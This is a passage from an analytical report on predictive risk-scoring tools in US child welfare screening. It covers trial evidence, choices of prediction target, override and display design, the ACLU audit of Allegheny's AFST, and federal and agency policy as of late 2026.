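of never having a team see its score. Most families with repeated referrals would end up with some exposure to the tool, which would hide any difference in what happened to their children later.

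Another possible reason is that Douglas County's teams saw the score only after making a preliminary decision. If a score helps by redirecting workers' attention, it can do little once the discussion is largely over. This remains a guess, because no trial has directly compared showing the score before and after the discussion. But it would explain the difference even if workers in both counties were equally willing to change their minds.

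Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues instead think the effects were modest because caseworkers discounted middling scores and those they disagreed with. This probably explains why decisions changed little, but it explains less well why children would fail to benefit, because the teams in the other county didn't follow the scores either.

### A trial in which decisions followed the score

A risk score can change workers' decisions as well as prompt discussion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk then received more services and more of them entered foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals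 for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

This result shows that a score can affect decisions in ways other than through attention to other facts. It is also evidence against the idea that child welfare workers generally distrust scores. But the fall in later referrals is hard to interpret, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family. More placements could therefore reduce referrals even if some were unnecessary. Hospital records would be a better test, though they are also incomplete.

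The developers' involvement differed between the two Colorado trials. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the developers supplied the scores and carried out the random assignment, and the study belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and a Princeton research centre funded their work. By August 2020, before the trial began, they had registered their plans in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, but they had not decided how to combine the hospital outcomes. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the Douglas County evaluation as independent, and its researchers had no part in developing the DCDA.

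### Too few deaths to count

None of this shows whether scores prevent deaths. Grimon and Mills didn't measure deaths, and a child who died at home would have no further hospital visits, which would count as a good outcome on the harm index. Even diagnosed maltreatment was so rare that the trial had little chance of detecting a change in it.

Suppose that an outcome affects one child in 2,000 and that access to a score would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a trial would need about

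(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0005 + 0.00025) / 0.00025² = 94,000

children in each group, and more once the calculation allows for siblings. That is about 40 times as many children as Grimon and Mills had. Even a trial that covered every referral in a large county would take many years to reach that number.

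## What the evidence implies for the design of tools

Caseworkers usually go against a score because they have information the model lacks, or because they are concerned with immediate danger while the model predicts placement. An agency can work on both problems by changing the screen, the rules, the model's target and the facts that go into the score. The screening records and interviews suggest these remedies rather than models that learn better from rare events, which would be the main need if outlier cases caused most of the disagreement. Severe harm still needs special treatment, since a child could die if one case is missed.

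### Placement, injury or both

Placement has a decent record as a prediction target, since children with high AFST scores suffer far more abuse injuries than those with low scores. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), this finding deserves much more attention from the media and child welfare leaders.

The drawback is a feedback loop, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) describe in *The Devil is in the Details*, their 2023 audit of the AFST. The score influences which families the county investigates, and some investigations end in removal. A later version of the model may then learn from removals that an earlier version helped cause.

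An agency could predict severe injury instead, and the choice can reverse the order of two families. Suppose that referral A has a 35% chance of placement and a 0.2% chance of an injury needing hospital treatment, while referral B has a 4% chance of placement and a 1% chance of such an injury. To combine the two risks in one ranking, the agency must decide how many placements a severe injury should count for. If that number is w, the combined scores are

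A = 0.35 + 0.002w and B = 0.04 + 0.01w.

B ranks first when 0.008w is greater than 0.31, that is, when w is above about 39. Since w is how much worse the agency considers a severe injury, no dataset can supply it.

The injury estimates are also uncertain. If the 1% for B comes from ten injuries among 1,000 similar children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. B ranks first only if w is above 103 at the bottom of that range, or above 19 at the top. So two officials who share the same values could still disagree about which family to visit first.

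The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual disclosure required by city law, describes a model that predicts whether investigators will confirm an allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) calls this outcome "severe harm", although it could presumably include a confirmed slap. Confirmed abuse is common enough to train a model on, but ACS's own investigators decide what counts as confirmed. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that Black families can face more scrutiny of a child's injuries than white families in similar circumstances. If so, the model's predictions will reflect that disparity.

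A tool that targets the worst outcomes doesn't necessarily reduce them. Rapid Safety Feedback, the tool that Illinois abandoned, looks for factors common in child deaths, such as a child under three or a parent's partner in the home. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a consultancy's overview, cites a 2022 evaluation that found no significant fall in later severe maltreatment among the children the tool flagged. The problem may be what agencies did after a child was flagged, rather than the tool's focus on the worst outcomes.

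Showing separate scores for placement and injury would avoid having to fix w in advance. It would also help a team see whether it disagrees with the estimate or cares about a different outcome. The drawback is that staff who already find one number hard to interpret would have to interpret a second, which is based on far fewer events.

### Rules for a few grave facts

A separate rule can send a referral to an investigator whatever its score, so that the response to a rare fact doesn't depend on a weight fitted to five families. The rule could cover facts such as a current injury to a baby or a sibling's earlier death from abuse. Pennsylvania law already works this way for abuse reports and, according to the ACLU, for reports of severe neglect.

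Narrow rules would add little work. In a year with as many GPS referrals as Allegheny had in 2017, a rule for allegations categorised as causing a child's death would cover about 47 referrals, and a rule for those categorised as imminent risk would cover about 411. Screeners presumably investigate many of these already, so the rules would add fewer investigations than that.

Before it had a model, ACS chose cases for extra review by broad criteria, such as a child under one or a caregiver who had misused drugs or alcohol. An internal audit that The Markup obtained found that the model was better than the criteria had been at predicting which past cases had ended in harm. That is a good reason not to replace a score with a checklist of alarming facts, but it isn't a reason against keeping a few such facts outside the score.

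Grove and Meehl's broken leg example suggests how to choose rules for automatic investigation. A screener should be able to check the fact that triggers the rule, and its meaning should be plain. A sibling's death from abuse meets both tests if the records distinguish it from a death from illness, but a parent's drinking does not. Agencies also need a way to delete rules, because adding one is an easy response to a scandal. Ten such rules, each covering a different 2% of referrals, would send a fifth of all referrals to automatic investigation.

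Facts that lower the risk should be handled differently, because a rule that automatically screens out cases could be dangerous. When the adult with the worst record is in jail and has no contact with the child, the software could recalculate the score without him and show both results, say 19 and 12. The caseworker would then know how much of the 19 came from his records. Allegheny's screeners already ran such experiments unofficially. The second score would be rough, because the researchers fitted the weights with everyone included. A screener could also drop relatives until the score looked right, so the agency should log every recalculation.

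### Reading the caller's account

The model could use the caller's own words to estimate how serious an allegation is, which it can't do from a yes-or-no indicator. Few agencies seem to have tried this in a screening tool. The tool that Oregon's Department of Human Services described in 2019 used more than 180 variables, including the allegations and the type of reporter, but no text or voice.

Language models have made it much easier to pull facts out of notes. In *Moving Beyond ChatGPT* (2024), the social work researcher Brian Perron and colleagues used a language model to look for substance problems in child welfare investigation summaries. They ran it on their own computers so that confidential records stayed there, and its answers closely matched those of human experts. Finding a fact written in a record is much easier than predicting harm, and a worker can check the answer against the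 text.

Even accurate extraction produces many false flags when the fact is rare. If ten referrals in 1,000 describe an injury to a baby, software that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will raise nine or ten correct flags and about 20 false ones. That is acceptable if a flag leads someone to reread a paragraph, but much less so if it leads to an investigation.

Using the referral text to calculate the score is riskier. A referral narrative is the screener's summary of a call, so a score based on it also reflects the screener's opinion. If screeners write more vividly about families they intend to investigate, the score will partly reflect their own view while appearing independent. An angry former partner could also raise a score by telling a more frightening story.

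In Grimon and Mills's explanation of their trial, the score covers the family's history and workers concentrate on everything else. A score that included the allegation would also blur that division of labour. On present evidence, software that highlights grave facts for workers to read seems a better use of text than software that converts those facts into points.

### What the screen should show

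The ACLU audit shows how much the display matters. The auditors imagine a call about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The three children's scores are 5, 10 and 18, from youngest to oldest. Allegheny's screener would see only a high-risk label, because the 15-year-old's score is above 17 and at least one child is under 16. A caseworker could reasonably think the label absurd for the five-year-old, but the model also estimated a low risk for that child.

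This choice also affects racial gaps. The auditors found similar shares of Black and other families at most points on the scale when they looked at children's individual scores, but under the household rule, 33% of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size didn't explain the gap. The simplest remedy is to show a score for every child, as some agencies have done.

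| Place | What staff see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The highest score in the household, or a high-risk or low-risk label | Before the screener's recommendation |
| Douglas County | A score from 1 to 20, with the placement rate for each score | After a preliminary decision |
| Grimon and Mills's trial | Every child's score from 1 to 20 | After hearing the allegation |
| Oregon (2019 design) | Two scores from 1 to 4 for every child, and the highest of each | After entering the details of the report |
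| New York City | No score | Never |

Douglas County's teams found middle scores useless, and Oregon's scale came close to hiding such scores. A 1 meant the lowest 10% of estimates and a 4 roughly the highest 5%, so about 85% of children got a 2 or a 3. Hiding middle scores altogether would save staff from trying to interpret an 8 or a 12. But even a middle score may be worth showing if scores help by summarising a family's history.

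Showing probabilities would give caseworkers some of the information that a rank hides, particularly at the top of the scale. Douglas County's teams never discussed the placement rates on their screen, so a chart might work less well than a sentence such as "Of 100 children with this score, about 55 went into placement within two years and 45 did not." For severe injury, "1%" shown alone could reassure people who ought to be worried, so the screen should also give the average risk for comparison.

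Neither display shows when the model has little information about a family. A family that moved from another state last month may have a low score because the county has no records on them. Wealthier families may have low scores for the same reason. As the ACLU notes, the AFST's health records come from public agencies, so parents who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in them. With a warning such as "no records before June", the screener would know not to be reassured by a score of 3. Such a warning would also have helped during Allegheny's software fault, when failed queries came back as zeros.

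A second warning could appear when few past families had a similar combination of facts. This is the closest thing to a direct remedy for cases that are outliers in the recorded facts. The warning has to be rare to be useful, because with hundreds of variables almost every family is unusual in some way.

The evidence is mixed on when workers should see the score. Showing it after they have made a first judgement keeps that judgement independent and leaves a clear record of what the score changed. Yet in the trial that reduced hospital visits, workers saw the score before they began their discussion. An agency could find out which order works better for its own teams by assigning one at random to each referral.

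### Defaults and who may override them

Allegheny's records show that defaults change more decisions than scores alone, so a mistaken default does more damage. The worry about outliers applies mainly to low scores, where staff might, out of habit, screen out a child who is in grave danger but has few records. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the low-risk default never applies if a child is under seven. This safeguard keeps it from covering babies, who are the most likely to die of maltreatment.

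Overrides should be easiest when they guard against the mistake that is hardest to undo. A single screener could be free to investigate a family despite a low-risk default, while a decision to leave a high-scoring family alone would need a supervisor and a reason. Agencies should still allow overrides that lower the risk level, which Bosk's State A banned, because some complaints about high scores rest on facts anyone could check. Managers also should not treat the override rate as a measure of disobedience, because staff will then follow scores they believe are wrong.

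### Checking the reasons later

Allegheny's supervisors already give written reasons for overriding the high-risk default. These reasons would be far more useful if someone checked how the children fared. Having supervisors choose from a short list of standard reasons, such as "the adult with the record has left", "an open case already covers this" and "the allegation is minor", would make this possible. Analysts could then link the overrides to hospital records.

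The fairest comparison is among high-scoring children whom staff screened out, grouped by the reason staff gave. The agency investigated none of them on that occasion, so differences between the groups can't come from that investigation. Suppose staff gave "the adult has left" as the reason for 400 children who scored 20. At the rates in the Pittsburgh hospital study, about 58 would have a hospital visit for an injury and eight would have one for an abuse injury. If only 40 had a visit for any injury, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the reason would look sound. If only four had a visit for an abuse injury, the agency could conclude little, since chance alone would produce a number that low about one time in ten.

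Overrides of low scores are harder to judge from hospital records, because if a child isn't injured after an investigation, the records won't show whether the investigation prevented an injury. For these cases, the agency would have to rely on what investigators found at the home.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, Maria De-Arteaga, who also helped study Allegheny's software fault, and her colleagues propose that risk models learn from workers' decisions as well as from outcomes. Usually only one worker or team decides each referral, so the records don't show directly where experts agree. The researchers therefore fit a model to past decisions and estimate how much each of its predictions depends on particular workers. If the model confidently predicts "investigate", and would do so even if any one worker's decisions counted for less, they infer that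 experts agree. The risk model then learns from the shared decision for those referrals and from what happened to the child for the rest.

Training a risk model on workers' decisions to investigate, as well as on placements, could keep it from underrating referrals where a visit prevents placement. Suppose workers almost always investigate when a toddler is found alone in the street, and the visit usually solves the problem. The records will show few placements, so a model trained only on placements will rate such referrals as safe to ignore.

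However, workers may agree because they share a prejudice rather than an insight, and the method would build that prejudice into the score. The method also needs enough similar cases to detect agreement, so it suits serious dangers that workers see often. For a danger that has come up five times in ten years, a written rule is still the better tool.

### The audit of the AFST and the county's answer

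The ACLU and HRDAG worked from the county's own data and model weights. They objected to the household score and to variables that mark people permanently, whatever parents do, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. That variable applied to 65% of referrals involving Black households and 40% of other referrals. For any history of juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%.

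The auditors then refitted the model without the "ever in" variables, and its AUC fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. They conclude that including such variables is a policy choice, not a technical necessity. They are right, but the small drop doesn't show that the variables are useless for every family, because what happens to small groups barely affects the AUC. Removing the variables also would not have done much for racial equality. Among referrals with at least five children, the gap in high-risk labels between Black and other households fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

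A time limit might be a better compromise. Oregon's model used only the previous 18 months of history, partly because its computer system was new. Such a limit stops old history from counting against a family, but it would also exclude a child's death from abuse three years ago, so such events would need a separate rule.

The most serious finding concerns disability. In the auditors' comparison of otherwise identical records, scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioural health services. A parent who sought treatment could therefore look riskier than one who needed it but did not seek it. Despite its title, HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* concludes only that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents.

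The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and received none. In March, its spokesman also declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms, according to ABC 17 News. By then, the Justice Department was reportedly examining the tool. WESA (2023) reported that a Pittsburgh lawyer had complained to the department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability, and that the county said it had not heard from the department.

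In April 2024 the county defended the AFST more fully in a review of the research. It argued that the tool reduces racial disparities, and that critics' objections in one set of discussion groups "did not appear justified". Its main evidence was an early version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals fell by 83%. In the 2026 version that gap falls by about 65%, and the estimated reduction in the racial gap in removals is about 50%, down from 73%.

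The two sides are partly answering different questions. The county compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and finds that the racial gap narrowed. The auditors look at which households the tool labels high risk, and find that Black households get that label more often. Both findings can be true, because screeners' decisions without the tool were also unequal. The county's figures on race are not evidence against the finding about disability.

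### The case for not scoring families

Some critics would rather have no scores at all, partly because families can't contest a score they don't know about. According to The Markup, ACS doesn't tell parents, their lawyers or caseworkers when its model flags a case. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the lack of due process. Another objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. The ACLU argues that child welfare agencies treat poverty as a personal failing and respond with surveillance. On that view, finding a better way to choose families for a harmful intervention is no improvement. Some parents and social workers in Pittsburgh said the money for such models should go to families instead.

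Agencies still have to make predictions without a risk score. Erin Dalton, the Allegheny official, defended the tool in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* by pointing out that staff make some 15,000 of these decisions a year on very imperfect information. About two-thirds of states use some version of SDM, the points-based checklist, so an agency that drops a model will often go back to a checklist. The objection to judging parents by their past applies to these checklists as well.

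The critics' argument about harm is harder to answer because it concerns what agencies do after the score, so validation studies can't settle it. The best evidence against it so far is Grimon and Mills's trial, in which hospital visits fell without any increase in investigations, but this is a single trial with wide margins of error. An agency has little reason to start scoring families if it has no plan for helping those with high scores, or no staff to carry out the plan.

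### Where agencies stand in late 2026

The US federal government now promotes these tools. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), which calls predictive models more accurate and consistent than manual checklists and recommends them for uses ranging from hotline screening to matching children with foster carers. It says trials and other studies show a "potential" to improve safety, which is a fair description of the evidence. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes an ACF report, which also warns that the tools can't substitute for a strong workforce.

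In August, ACF awarded grants to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026). Each receives roughly $600,000 for three years, and work is due to begin on 30 September. Only some of the projects concern hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Others deal with foster placements or paperwork. States that did not receive an award can still have the federal government pay half of certain costs.

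ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires grantees to re-examine the model's weights over time, check whether their risk thresholds suit local conditions, and allow "opportunities for clinical overrides". Its list of requirements doesn't prescribe a target. The document also bars spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law permits, which could discourage agencies from measuring racial gaps like those the ACLU found.

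Some advocates claim much more than the federal brief does. FREOPP, a think tank, links the AFST to a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths but cites no study for the figure. A count as small as Allegheny's earlier 21 cases would typically vary by four or five, or about 22%, by chance alone, so a 23% fall would be very weak evidence that the tool had an effect.

Several agencies have dropped their predictive tools. Oregon modelled its tool on the AFST and worked harder than most on fairness, setting different score thresholds for different racial groups to make the model's error rates more nearly equal. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the state had told staff to stop using the tool at the end of June. Oregon switched to SDM and said the change would reduce disparities in investigations. California's state government tested a hotline model for three years, then dropped it after concluding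 that it wouldn't make children safer and might increase racial bias. Los Angeles County, however, found no increase in racial bias in its own pilot and adopted its tool permanently.

New York has kept its model but removed the score from casework almost entirely. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* reports that ACS built the model after the deaths of two children. The software ranks each case on the tenth day of the investigation, and a quality assurance unit reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 cases a year, starting with the highest-ranked. Reviewers look for gaps in the work and ask the field office to fix them, but neither they nor the investigators see the score.

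This design avoids most of the conflict that other agencies have struggled with, because caseworkers don't see the score and so can't disagree with it. It also suits a model whose flags ACS's own audit described as "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because a wrong flag leads first to a second look at the file. But the review can still lead to more visits and more calls to teachers, without the family ever learning why.

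Critics' descriptions of the model are partly out of date. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) repeats The Markup's account of 279 variables and training cases from 2013 and 2014, but the city's March 2026 disclosure describes a model retrained on investigations from 2012 to 2022, using only the agency's own records. In the disclosure, ACS does not say whether any families appear in both the training and the test data for this model, although it states that none do for some of its other models. Such overlap inflated the AFST's first accuracy figures.

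Nobody knows whether the reviews protect children. ACS told The Markup that it hadn't studied their effect on how cases end and that an experiment wasn't feasible. But the unit can review only about 6% of investigations, so many families just below the cut-off must closely resemble those just above it. ACS could compare later hospital visits in the two groups without running an experiment or taking a review away from any family.
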